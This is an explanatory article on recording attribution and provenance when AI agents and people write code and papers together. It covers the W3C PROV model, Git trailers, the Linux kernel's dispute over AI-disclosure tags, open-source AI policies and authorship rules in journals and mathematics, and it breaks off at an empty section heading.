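# Attribution and Provenance Records for Work Made by AI Agents and People

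## What must a record of contributions answer?

An attribution record names whoever made a piece of work. A provenance record is structured data on the inputs, steps and contributors that produced it. People have kept both for centuries, in bylines, workshop ledgers and laboratory notebooks, and more recently in the change histories of software. AI agents make these records harder to keep, because one document or program may now pass through several AI systems that each write part of it, on instructions from people who never read the result line by line.

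An agent here is an AI system that uses tools to take actions towards a goal. Most current agents consist of a language model and an ordinary program that runs it. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools (read a file, run a test, send a message). The model picks a tool, and the program carries out the action and returns the result. This repeats until the model judges the goal met or reaches a limit. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

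Agents can also delegate work to other agents, called sub-agents, which no person instructs directly. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "AI agent" for a single system and "agentic AI" generally for several coordinated agents that break a task down and delegate the pieces. Sub-agents are often short-lived. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) notes that systems increasingly create, clone and destroy agents for single tasks, so fast that giving each one lasting credentials becomes impractical. Someone who asks a week later which agent did something may find that the agent no longer exists.

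A multi-agent workflow is any job in which several agents, usually with some people among them, pass work to one another. One agent's output is the next one's input, so mistakes pass from one agent to the next too. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) presents a record format for tracing them. Inspecting the finished product doesn't help much because, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out, even a correct final answer does not reveal what evidence it rested on or whether the agent's tool calls were justified.

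### One patch, five contributors

Suppose Ana depends on an open-source library, which is public code that anyone may propose changes to. The library has a bug, and she asks her agent to fix it. She mentions in her prompt that she must finish before her medical leave.

The agent writes lines 1 to 40 of a 60-line patch (a proposed set of changes to the code). It has a sub-agent, running on another model, write lines 41 to 60. The library project's own reviewing agent then rewrites lines 31 to 40. Ben, a maintainer (someone who can accept changes), merges the patch into the library.

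Of the 60 lines in the merged patch, 30 are unchanged from what Ana's agent wrote, 20 came from the sub-agent and 10 from the reviewing agent. Ana and Ben wrote none. A note reading "written by Ana's agent" would therefore be correct for only half the lines. The patch would not exist without Ana, but a note reading "by Ana" would be incorrect for every line.

### Five things that people run together

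Attribution is about who made the thing, and the answer depends on how large a piece of the work one asks about. The whole patch has at least three makers, while line 35 has one, or arguably two, because the reviewing agent could see an earlier version when it wrote.

Provenance covers more than that. *PROV-DM* (2013), the provenance data model from the web standards body W3C, defines it as a record of the people, institutions, entities and activities involved in producing, influencing or delivering a thing. This includes Ana's prompt and the ten lines that the reviewing agent replaced, even if no trace of either survives in the library.

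An audit log is a record of actions in time order, kept so that others can check them later. The log of Ana's agent would list the files it opened and the commands it ran, including those that did not contribute to the final work. Casper and Mindermann treat recording actions and identifying who took them as separate principles. "Traceable identity" covers which agent did what, for whom and with what authorisation. "Auditability" means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify the actions afterwards. A system can easily have one without the other. For example, if Ana's agent and its sub-agent share an account, the log may list every command in the correct order without showing which of them ran it.

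A complete log is also not an explanation. Wang and colleagues distinguish what happened, what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it, and note that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything. Ana's deadline is a milder case. It may have influenced the patch by pushing her agent towards a quick fix over a thorough one, but it is not evidence that any line of the patch is correct.

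Authorship concerns credit, and communities settle it by convention. One project might credit Ana for finding the bug and directing the repair, while another might deny her credit because she only typed a request. Counting lines doesn't settle which project is right. The term "attribution" can be confusing because people often use it to mean giving credit, and W3C's own examples label one attribution "authorship" and another "editorship".

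Accountability is about who answers for the work when it goes wrong. *Trust by design* (Wee, 2026) contrasts it with authenticity, the concern that deepfakes brought to public attention. Watermarks and similar tools help a viewer judge whether a picture is authentic, but they can't establish what an autonomous system did and under whose authority. Accountability requires a responsible human, a named person who accepts the duty to answer for a contribution. That could equally be Ana, as the principal, or Ben, who let the patch in, but nothing in the story so far shows that either of them agreed to the role.

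### The PROV vocabulary

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV in 2013 so that different systems could exchange provenance records. PROV has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car, or an idea. An activity occurs over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is something that bears some form of responsibility for an activity, the existence of an entity, or another agent's actions.

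PROV's definition of an agent is much wider than the one above. It includes people and organisations as well as running software, so Ana, the project and the sub-agent all qualify. "PROV agent" will refer to this wider sense, and "agent" alone will still mean an AI system.

Relations connect the three types. W3C put their names in the past tense because a provenance record describes what has already happened. Four matter most:

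- *wasGeneratedBy* links an entity to the activity that produced it.
- *wasDerivedFrom* links an entity to an earlier one that somebody transformed, updated or built upon to make it.
- *wasAttributedTo* links an entity to a PROV agent that bears some responsibility for its existence.
- *actedOnBehalfOf* links a PROV agent to another one that delegated the work and keeps some responsibility for the outcome.

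Two supporting relations start from an activity: *used* points to its inputs, and *wasAssociatedWith* points to the PROV agents that had a part in it. An entity has fixed aspects, and changing any of them produces a new entity. Lines 31 to 40 therefore appear twice in Ana and Ben's graph, once as Ana's agent wrote them and once as they stood after the project's agent changed them. Each row below represents one arrow, except the row for the merged patch's sources, which represents three.

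| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | wasAttributedTo | Ana |
| First writing session | used | prompt |
| Lines 1–30 | wasGeneratedBy | first writing session |
| Old lines 31–40 | wasGeneratedBy | first writing session |
| Lines 41–60 | wasGeneratedBy | second writing session |
| New lines 31–40 | wasGeneratedBy | review |
| New lines 31–40 | wasDerivedFrom | old lines 31–40 |
| Merged patch | wasGeneratedBy | merge |
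| Merged patch | wasDerivedFrom | lines 1–30, new lines 31–40, lines 41–60 |
| Lines 1–30 | wasAttributedTo | Ana's agent |
| Old lines 31–40 | wasAttributedTo | Ana's agent |
| Lines 41–60 | wasAttributedTo | sub-agent |
| New lines 31–40 | wasAttributedTo | reviewing agent |
| Merge | wasAssociatedWith | Ben |
| Ana's agent | actedOnBehalfOf | Ana |
| Sub-agent | actedOnBehalfOf | Ana's agent |
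| Reviewing agent | actedOnBehalfOf | the project |

Most of this is bookkeeping, but a few rows support weaker conclusions than they seem to.

The delegation chain is the ordered list of parties through which authority passed from Ana to the sub-agent. If the sub-agent acted for Ana's agent, and Ana's agent acted for Ana, a human reader concludes that the sub-agent acted for Ana. A program following PROV's rules can't draw that conclusion. PROV-Constraints, W3C's companion document on what may be inferred from a record, has a rule that both parties to a delegation were associated with the activity in question, but no rule that joins one delegation to the next. Whoever writes the record therefore has to name the same activity in both delegations. If the record states that the sub-agent acted for Ana's agent in the second writing session, and that Ana's agent acted for Ana in that same session,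 a program can infer that Ana was associated with the session.

Derivation is defined even more loosely. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas, so the painter used the paint but the painting does not derive from it. PROV requires some influence but sets no test for how much, so the row that derives the new lines 31–40 from the old ones is a judgement. If the reviewing agent deleted the ten lines and started afresh from the bug report, the row is probably wrong. W3C also chose not to make derivation transitive, so a program cannot conclude from the table that the merged patch derives from the old lines. That seems logically right to me, but it makes it harder to compute credit by following chains of derivations.

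In W3C's example of a PROV record, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the record also doesn't show how much responsibility each one bears. The same is true of Ana, Ben and the project.

Finally, a PROV record is someone's account of what happened, and two people may make conflicting assertions that are both valid PROV, according to the documentation of prov, a software library for working with such records. For example, Ana's agent might log the old lines 31–40 as correct while the project's agent logs them as faulty. W3C addresses this with the bundle, a named set of provenance statements that is itself an entity, so a reader can ask who wrote the account and when.

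### Who reads the record, and for what

W3C tried the model on one of its own documents and produced two records. One gave the authors' view and listed editors and contributors, which a person might use in a CV. The other traced requests and approvals through the publication process so that auditors could check whether staff had followed the rules. Ana and Ben's patch has at least five kinds of reader.

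A reviewer such as Ben reads the patch before the merge and wants to know where to look hardest, so he asks which lines came from which model, whether anyone tested them, and whether a person has read lines 41 to 60, which the reviewing agent left alone. The table doesn't show whether a person read those lines. It links Ben to the merge, but he could have merged the patch without reading it.

A security investigator who finds a flaw in line 35 months later needs to know whether it was already in the old version or the rewrite introduced it, what the agent had read just before it wrote the line, and where else the same agent left code. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) walks through a similar search. A blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's crime chart. She follows the record from the chart to Derek, the analyst who made it, then to the steps he took and the role each input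 played in them. She finds nothing wrong there, so she checks the underlying government dataset and discovers that data from one zip code is missing. The newspaper recorded nothing about its editing and the chart company nothing about its software, but Betty was lucky that the error lay elsewhere. If the software had dropped the zip code, she could not have traced the error past Derek.

A court would care less about line 35 than about authority and duty. It would ask who allowed the agent to submit code and within what limits, and whether Ana or Ben accepted responsibility for the result and in what words. It would also have to ask whether the record is genuine and who could have altered it since. A PROV graph can record the names and delegations, but it doesn't prove that its contents are true.

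The graph can omit work for which a person wants credit. Suppose Ana wants to list the fix on her CV, but the table shows only a prompt and a delegation for her. If she spent two days narrowing down the bug before she opened the agent, that work is missing because nobody recorded it as an activity. A short label on the finished patch might serve her better than the full graph. Software projects can already put such a label in a trailer, a line at the end of the message that accompanies a change.

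Ana is also the reader who wants the record to contain less. She may be happy for the world to know that she had the bug fixed, but not that she was about to go on medical leave. She mentioned the leave in her prompt, which is an input to the first writing session, and a thorough record keeps inputs. If her agent copied the prompt into the sub-agent's instructions, a second set of logs contains it too. Casper and Mindermann report Google's warning that logs become targets for attack, since they may contain what users typed.

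PROV statements need only an identifier for the prompt, so a public graph can show that the prompt existed and that Ana wrote it, while the text is kept under restricted access. Stronger privacy methods also exist. But the investigator has a fair claim to read the text. If the agent cut corners because Ana was in a hurry, her deadline is part of how the flaw got into the library.

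## How should agents and the people behind them be labelled in shared code?

Most open-source projects keep their history in Git, a program that stores each change as a commit: the changed lines together with a name, a date and a message. The trailers at the end of that message each have a keyword, a colon and a value, so programs can search for them, and since a full copy of a project includes its history, a trailer usually lasts as long as the code. If Ana's agent goes by the name Fixer, her patch could carry three of them:

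```
Signed-off-by: Ana <ana@example.org>
Co-authored-by: Fixer <fixer@example.com>
Assisted-by: Fixer:model-a
```

The lines look alike, but whoever adds them is making three unrelated claims.

### What each trailer asserts

A person who adds a Signed-off-by line certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short statement about the right to contribute. The signer vouches for one of three things: that they created the contribution, at least in part, and may submit it under the project's licence; that it builds on earlier work whose licence allows this; or that they received it from another person who had certified it, and haven't modified it. The signer also accepts that the project will keep a public record of the contribution indefinitely, including their personal details. The DCO doesn't cover quality, so Ana could honestly sign off a patch that doesn't work.

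A Co-authored-by line in a commit message credits the party it names, and GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, displays that party as a joint author of the commit. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), a survey of project policies, notes that some coding agents add themselves this way by default. There is a separate dispute over whether an agent can deserve the credit.

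Assisted-by makes the weakest claim, that somebody used a tool. Ana can add it without crediting Fixer or giving it any duty.

The rules for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, keep these claims separate. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* says that agents must not add Signed-off-by, because only a human can legally certify the DCO. The certificate is useful because others can hold the signer to it, which they can't do with an agent that has nothing to lose by making a false promise. The human submitter therefore has to review all the AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. These duties go well beyond the DCO, which doesn't require anyone to review the code.

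The certificate still doesn't fit Ana's patch well. She typed none of the 60 lines, so it is a stretch to claim that she created them in part. She also can't claim that another person certified them, since Fixer is not a person and cannot certify anything. The kernel document doesn't specify which ground she should rely on, but it makes her responsible for the patch either way.

A patch can also change after someone has signed it. Ana signs when she submits the patch, and the project's reviewing agent then rewrites lines 31 to 40. Her sign-off is now on a patch with ten lines she has never seen. Ben can't pass the patch on as unmodified, so he would have to ask Ana to sign the final version or sign for the ten lines himself.

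### How kernel developers adopted a tag and turned against it

Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, proposed the written rules in December 2025, in a patch titled *[PATCH v2] docs*. Levin addressed part of the text to language models themselves, with an instruction to read the rules before contributing. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still has the last word on what enters it, merged the document on 10 February 2026, according to the file's history log. It shipped with Linux 7.0, as It's FOSS reported in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. Contributors were to name both the agent and the model:

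```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The optional slots at the end are for specialised programs that search code for known kinds of mistake. Contributors should leave out everyday tools such as compilers and editors.

It was unclear from the start how much AI help required a label. Levin (2026), in *Re: How should we handle using AI for reviewing commits?*, quotes a case from the developer Theodore Tso. An AI review bot had flagged problems in a kernel change, and Tso made a patch to address them. The code contained no AI output, but the commit message did, because Tso had quoted the bot's concerns in it.

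The larger argument began on 1 July 2026, when Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, asked in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* (2026) why the project wanted to know which assistant someone had used. Brauner saw no use for the details and complained that the project's history had started to work like "a free advertising platform" for AI companies. Most people outside the core group ignored the rule anyway. Brauner would have preferred to drop disclosure altogether, but offered the compromise `Assisted-by: LLM` (large language model), which would still warn reviewers who wanted to take special care.

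In *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, Jonathan Corbet (2026), who looks after the kernel's documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. Developers could find commits that might be tainted if a court ruled against the model in a copyright case, or that might contain a certain kind of security flaw if the model turned out to be prone to it. Corbet would not guess whether either use would ever materialise. He counted 706 tagged commits in 7.2-rc1, the first test version of Linux 7.2, or about 5% of the total, and thought the project should either enforce the rule seriously or drop it.

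Both reasons serve somebody who investigates the code later but do little for someone reviewing a patch today. Much of the dispute is about which of these readers the tag is for.

The next day another developer, Jeff Layton, sent a patch to remove the requirement entirely. He argued that not everyone complies, that the tag advertises proprietary products, and that nobody has made clear what the data is for (patch and reasons reproduced in Pinchart, 2026, *Re: [PATCH] Documentation*). Laurent Pinchart pointed out that a separate kernel document on generated content still asked contributors to disclose their tools, so deleting the tag would leave that request in place.

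Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, answered Layton's points one by one in an exchange quoted in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation* (Stoakes, 2026). He said that the project should get people to comply if they weren't doing so, and that people could make up a vendor name if the real one was the problem. He wanted to know when someone had used an LLM so that he could review the patch accordingly, and he already found the tag useful for many patches in the arehe maintained, adding that anyone who lied when asked would bear the blame.

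This is a good argument for having some label, but a poor defence of the one the kernel had, because Kroah-Hartman's use needs neither the model's name nor a permanent record. Tso, quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026) in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation*, also objected to the name on practical grounds, since some developers work with unreleased models whose names aren't public. Tso added that the program around the model increasingly matters too, since one such program can run several models.

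Others wanted to know what the model had done. Pinchart (2026) quotes a developer whose sample labels ranged from translating the commit message to having generated everything without understanding any of it. In the Layton thread, another developer asked what level of help should require the tag, and listed a patch that an LLM produced in one go separately from one that its submitter had carefully reviewed. In Pinchart's reading, which Stoakes quotes, most participants thought the most important information was how people had used AI.

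Mauro Carvalho Chehab doubted that any tag would help. He compared tagging to crediting a compiler or a search engine, and found bad AI-generated patches easy to spot from their useless comments and needless rewrites. He suggested having Sashiko, the kernel's AI review bot, flag suspect patches, which he expected to be more reliable than asking people to disclose their AI use. This would catch careless patches, but it wouldn't help much with plausible patches that contain subtle flaws, where reviewers most need a warning.

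The developers settled on Brauner's compromise for the time being. On 22 July Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, put `Assisted-by: LLM` forward for final comments, while worrying aloud about whether there was really a consensus. At least one maintainer had been stripping the tags out of patches before applying them. Ryabitsev (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] coding-assistants*, offered a variant that Konstantin Ryabitsev had already tried out:

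```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

A developer can easily teach an agent to write this, and a reviewer learns how the contributor used the model but not whose model it was. Ryabitsev did not ask Corbet to include it in that round. By August the shorter wording was in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* in linux-next, the branch where developers collect changes for an upcoming release. Linux 7.2 was already in testing, so 7.3 was probably the first release to include the new wording. The ban on agents signing off did not change.

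The compromise lasted less than three months. In October Levin, who had proposed the original document, suggested dropping the Assisted-by requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test version had the tag, though developers believed AI use was much wider. Many contributors did not know of the rule, and others left the tag off deliberately. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the requirement.

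The share had roughly doubled since July, but a reviewer still couldn't learn much from a missing tag. Suppose half of all patches had AI help and every tag is accurate. Out of 100 patches, 10 have the tag and another 40 should but don't. A reviewer who sees an untagged patch would then estimate the chance of AI help at 40 in 90, or 44%, down from 50% before checking for a tag.

Pinchart argued that the project still needed clear expectations, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that he would not make rules against using particular tools, and that developers should understand their code however they had written it. This is a reasonable argument against banning tools, but a disclosure rule doesn't ban any, and reviewers may want to know about a tool without wanting to ban it.

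Maintainers still wanted contributors to disclose how they had made a patch once the tag was gone, according to the Linux news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). They wanted the disclosure in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, rather than in the permanent change history. LPAR, a critical blog, objects that it will then be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect. This loss is real but limited, because most AI use was probably untagged, and a search of the history would have missed most of the relevant commits anyway.

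The October reports disagree about whether the removal was final. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) described it as decided and seemingly certain to proceed. A day later, Linuxiac cautioned that no one had merged the change yet. Linux 7.4, which reached its second test version on 8 November, would be the natural release for it, but both reports came too early to show whether it went in. Torvalds (2026) noted in *Linux 7.4-rc2*, his announcement of that version, that AI had once again driven many of the fixes, and proposed to stop mentioning it and take it for granted. If he is right, a tag that records only the presence of AI will soon do very little to distinguish one patch from another.

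### What other projects ask for

Two surveys from 2026 cover a much wider group of projects. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) searched 1,000 of the most popular repositories on GitHub for rules on contributors' use of AI. Hora and colleagues then extended that work to 2,000 repositories and 36 well-known projects and organisations. The samples overlap, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

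| | Hora and Robbes | Hora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies found | 118 | 281 |
| Require disclosure | 60 (51%) | 137 (48.8%) |
| Explicitly do not require it | 4 (3%) | 13 (4.6%) |
| Give no guidance on it | 54 (46%) | 131 (46.6%) |

These are percentages of policies, and most projects have no policy. In the larger survey, 245 of the 2,000 repositories had one, so fewer than 7% of all the projects examined require disclosure.

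Some of the projects said to require disclosure use softer wording. Hora and Robbes list Electron, a toolkit for desktop applications, among the projects that require it, but the text they quote only encourages it. Other projects ask for disclosure only when the AI's share is "significant" or "substantial". Godot, a game engine, is more specific and presumes that a change of under 15 lines is trivial. If Godot's maintainers applied that threshold to each agent separately, the reviewing agent's ten lines in Ana's patch would not need to be disclosed.

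On what to disclose, Hora and colleagues counted 122 stated requirements, some of them from the same policy:

| What contributors must state | Requirements |
|---|---|
| A description of how they used AI | 56 (46%) |
| The agent's name | 40 (33%) |
| The extent of AI use | 16 (13%) |
| The model version | 9 (7%) |
| Which code the AI generated | 1 (1%) |

The kernel's original requirement for a model version was thus rare. Of the locations that policies specify, 65% are the description of a pull request (the page where someone proposes a change and others discuss it) and 27% are the commit message, which the kernel chose. Most projects seem to want the information for review and don't insist on putting it in the permanent history. The kernel developers moved in the same direction in October.

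Projects also disagree on how to label AI help, so a contributor who follows one project's rules can break another's. Apache Kafka, a data-streaming system, accepts either Co-Authored-By or Generated-by. RustPython requires Assisted-by with the agent and model, and forbids Co-authored-by. Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, requires disclosure but bars both co-author and assisted-by trailers for AI, according to an LWN report that Pinchart passed on during the kernel dispute.

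The widest gap is between picoclaw, an AI assistant whose developers built much of it with AI, and psf/requests, a widely used Python library. Every pull request to picoclaw must state one of three levels:

- *Fully AI-generated:* AI wrote the code, and the contributor reviewed and validated it.
- *Mostly AI-generated:* AI produced the draft, and the contributor made significant modifications.
- *Mostly human-written:* the contributor led, and AI gave suggestions or nothing at all.

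The requests project allows LLM tools but not unsupervised agents. Contributors must remove any LLM co-author tags and "take full ownership of every line".

Picoclaw's maintainers also hold the contributor responsible for everything submitted, but they treat a mention of the AI as helpful to reviewers. The requests rule makes most sense if its maintainers fear that crediting a model lets the human shift some of the blame to it. Others share that fear. Among the policy changes that Hora and colleagues examined, one project discouraged listing agents as commit authors, and the researchers classified that change as enforcing human accountability.

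Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, offer a way to understand such differences by sorting 67 prominent projects into three orientations based on their rules. They did not try to estimate how common each rule is. Prohibitionist projects refuse AI contributions. Boundary-and-accountability projects set conditions on AI use and on the person behind it. Quality-first projects apply their ordinary standards and see little need for AI-specific rules. Torvalds took a position close to quality-first in October, while Kroah-Hartman's defence of the tag in July fits the boundary-and-accountability orientation. Maintainers of the same project can evidently differ in orientation, which may be part of why the kernel's rule satisfied so few of them.

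### Four labels for Ana's patch

Ana's patch is a hard case for any of these rules because three agents running on up to three models wrote it. The table shows the shortest label that each design allows.

| Design | One-line label | What the line omits |
|---|---|---|
| Name the model | `Assisted-by: Fixer:model-a` | The sub-agent and the reviewing agent, which wrote half the lines |
| Name the kind of tool | `Assisted-by: LLM` | How many agents took part, and what any of them did |
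| State the extent of use | `Assisted-by: LLM [codegen]` | Which agent wrote which part, and that one replaced another's work |
| Name the responsible human | `Signed-off-by: Ana <ana@example.org>` | That any agent took part |

Every line in the table is true, and naming the model is still the most misleading of the four. A reader who sees one model will naturally assume that it wrote the patch. An investigator who later searches the history for the sub-agent's model, perhaps because of a newly discovered weakness, will not find this commit. The obvious repair is one line for each agent:

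```
Assisted-by: Fixer:model-a
Assisted-by: Fixer-subagent:model-b
Assisted-by: ReviewBot:model-c
Signed-off-by: Ana <ana@example.org>
```

The search now works, but Ana can't write this label alone. She may not know that Fixer delegated anything, so Fixer would have to report its sub-agent. The reviewing agent checked the patch after she submitted it, so the project would have to add a line for that agent. Ben learns that three models were involved but still has to check all 60 lines. Even if he knows that model B often makes mistakes in error handling, he can't tell which 20 lines to suspect.

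Ben already knows more than he would learn from a tag that names only the kind of tool. His project runs a reviewing agent, and if its rewrites count as assistance, every patch it rewrites gets the tag, including those a person wrote by hand. A similar question came up among the kernel developers in July, when one of them wondered, in a message that Stoakes (2026) quotes, whether to tag AI review tools such as Sashiko too. According to Posch, the kernel project now has several leading models review each patch. If the tag covered reviewers, every patch would therefore carry it.

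A statement of extent is more useful to Ben, who can at least see that no person wrote the code. But the scales become ambiguous when applied to several agents. The maintainers of shap, a tool for explaining the output of machine-learning models, have the AI model Claude classify its own part as "autonomous" if it wrote the code independently or "assisted" if it implemented what the user directed. Ana directed Fixer and Fixer directed the sub-agent, so the first 40 lines of the patch are arguably assisted and the last 20 autonomous.

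Picoclaw's scale has a different flaw: it has no level for code the contributor hasn't reviewed. "Fully AI-generated" fits Ana's patch, but by choosing it she also declares that she reviewed and validated the code. If she never read lines 41 to 60, she can't honestly choose any level, because the other two imply that she did even more. Kornia, a computer-vision library, avoids this by defining "AI-generated" only by the agent's share of the work. Its maintainers admit that the boundary with "AI-assisted" is fuzzy and promise not to punish anyone for misjudging it. That promise seems wise, because a contributor who fears a penalty has a reason to pick "AI-assisted".

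Free-text notes of the kind that several kernel developers favoured would serve Ben best:

```
Assisted-by: LLM # wrote lines 1-40
Assisted-by: LLM # sub-agent wrote lines 41-60, unread by Ana
Assisted-by: LLM # project's review agent rewrote lines 31-40
```

He can now go straight to the last 20 lines. The notes will become inaccurate as soon as an edit shifts the line numbers, so they belong in the pull request rather than the permanent history, unless a line-level record keeps them up to date. They also take effort to write, and contributors have often failed to supply even a single word.

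If the label gives only the responsible human's name, Ben knows whom to ask but not where to look. The advantage of this design is that Ana can fill in the label correctly without knowing what any agent did, and it stays correct however many sub-agents Fixer used. It suits a project whose maintainers would inspect every patch with the same care anyway. But it relies more than the other designs on Ana's sign-off showing that she reviewed the patch, and the sign-off would look the same whether she had read it or not.

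All four designs share that weakness, because none requires a separate statement of what the human checked. Hora and colleagues found that 67% of policies demand a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing or being able to explain the code. Yet the disclosures they catalogued concern the AI's name, how someone used it and how much it did. A procedure in the kernel documentation for AI assistants that find and fix bugs, which appeared in linux-next by August, comes closer to what Ben needs. It requires an assistant to say explicitly if it could not reproduce the bug, or could not build or test its fix. For Ana's patch, the equivalent would be a sentence in the pull request: "I ran the tests, but I have not read lines 41 to 60."

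## Who gets credit when people and agents write together?

A commit can credit a contributor in one line and name someone responsible for the code in another. A scholarly paper usually has only its byline, the list of authors under the title, for both. Readers use it to decide whom to admire or hire and whom to email about a mistake. This works as long as the people who had the ideas can also defend them.

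### The rule that an author must answer for the work

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has long set four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, drafted the paper or critically revised it, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for the work.

An AI model can plausibly meet the first two conditions, but not the last. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, bars AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for the work (quoted in Lance Fortnow's 2026 post *Authorship in the AI Age* on the blog Computational Complexity). COPE adds that AI tools are not legal entities, so they can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI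 research agents* (Pennock, 2026) reaches the same conclusion on moral grounds and says scientists have a duty to oversee their agents, disclose what the agents contributed, and answer questions about the research.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computer science publisher, has a stricter rule, reproduced in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. Every author must be an identifiable human being who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for all the content. This excludes models, and ACM's ban on collective authorship also excludes companies.

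None of these rules requires an author to have typed the text. ICMJE and ACM both accept critical revision in place of drafting. Ana could therefore let an agent write the first draft of a paper and still qualify as an author, if enough of the thinking is hers and she revises the draft critically.

A byline also doesn't show who did what. Many journals therefore ask for a statement based on CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, a standard list of 14 roles. The roles include conceptualization (forming the aims of the research), methodology, software, validation and supervision, plus two for the text itself: writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing it. One person can hold several roles, and several people can share one. CRediT divides credit by task, so it doesn't show where a particular paragraph came from. It has no role for taking responsibility for the result, and it doesn't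 determine who counts as an author. ACM recommends the same roles for describing people who helped but don't qualify as authors.

Some researchers now describe their use of AI tools in a similar way. Kretschmer (2026) begins the essay *On AI Disclosures* by stating that he used a model to find and check facts, search for legal precedents, recall words when he knew only the definition, and help with the bibliography, and that he did all the writing himself.

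### Three kinds of byline in mathematics

Mathematicians began to dispute bylines openly in 2026, when AI systems started producing whole proofs. Abrishami found in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* that the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledging any use of AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. A smaller share, 6%, credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

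The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. It argues that mathematicians can judge each other on merit only if results have specific authors who take both the credit and responsibility for correctness. It also argues that models draw on published human work, often without citing it, and that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". It therefore says that mathematicians who use AI should search for the sources that made a result possible, and state in the paper if they can't find them.

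A dispute in September gave that second argument some force. OpenAI had announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 025*, a newsletter issue, that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster then asked whether private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had shaped the proof. If they had, a byline with only the company's name leaves out people whose ideas went into it. A computer had checked the proof, but as the mathematician Olga Holtz pointed out, such a check shows that a proof is correct but not who deserves credit for it.

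OpenAI has given two reasons for its bylines. In May its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, listed "OpenAI" as the only author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the Computational Complexity bloggers that the whole company had achieved the result, and that the people who prompted the model and checked the proof at the end shouldn't be singled out. In August the company presented ten more results with a statement that Silicon Reckoner reproduces. OpenAI argued that if an AI system produced the whole proof, naming people as its authors would give a false picture of what the system did and of what human intellectual work is. Its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness.

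The two reasons point to different bylines. If the reason is that hundreds of employees share an achievement, the problem is one that large physics collaborations have also faced. Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really* recounts that the team behind a particle detector at Stanford ruled in 1988 that all its physicists were authors of every physics paper, and that its engineers were also authors of the first. But those authors were people, whom a reader could look up and question. If the reason is that the system produced the argument, the accurate name is the model's.

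According to Silicon Reckoner, several mathematicians did not sign the Leiden Declaration because they believed that an AI system that generates a valid proof should, in certain circumstances, count as its author. One of the blog's readers similarly argued that, because ACM already makes every author responsible for the whole paper, a human author could answer for the AI's part, and the AI could be a co-author with no responsibility of its own. The byline would then show more accurately where the ideas came from, but readers could no longer assume that everyone listed can answer for the paper.

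Another reader thought that credit should go to whoever takes the blame. Holding someone accountable is only worthwhile if it makes a difference to them, and at present it makes no difference to software. This is a good argument against listing a model as an author, but it doesn't rule out listing OpenAI, since a company can lose a lawsuit or its reputation. COPE's point about legal entities doesn't exclude companies either. ACM excludes them only through its separate requirement of an identifiable human.

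Michael Harris, who writes Silicon Reckoner and belonged to the declaration's working group, concedes that the Leiden position doesn't follow from the concept of an author. He calls it political, a choice about how mathematicians want to organise their profession. That seems right, and it is a respectable reason, because hiring committees need to know what people have done and a byline of companies and models wouldn't help them. But the rule works best when some human deserves to be on the byline, and it leaves open whose name should go there when no human had the idea.

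Two proposals would narrow the problem. In Computational Complexity, Fortnow suggests that a model becomes a tool once its maker releases it, so the maker need not be a co-author of what other people do with it. Companies would then be listed as authors mostly for work done with unreleased models. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would credit only the human input that standard AI tools could not have reproduced, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation. Work the tools could have reproduced would not count, even if a person did it by hand. This standard would shift as the tools improve, so a proof that earned its author a job in spring could count for little by autumn.

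### What product teams say about tracing and ownership

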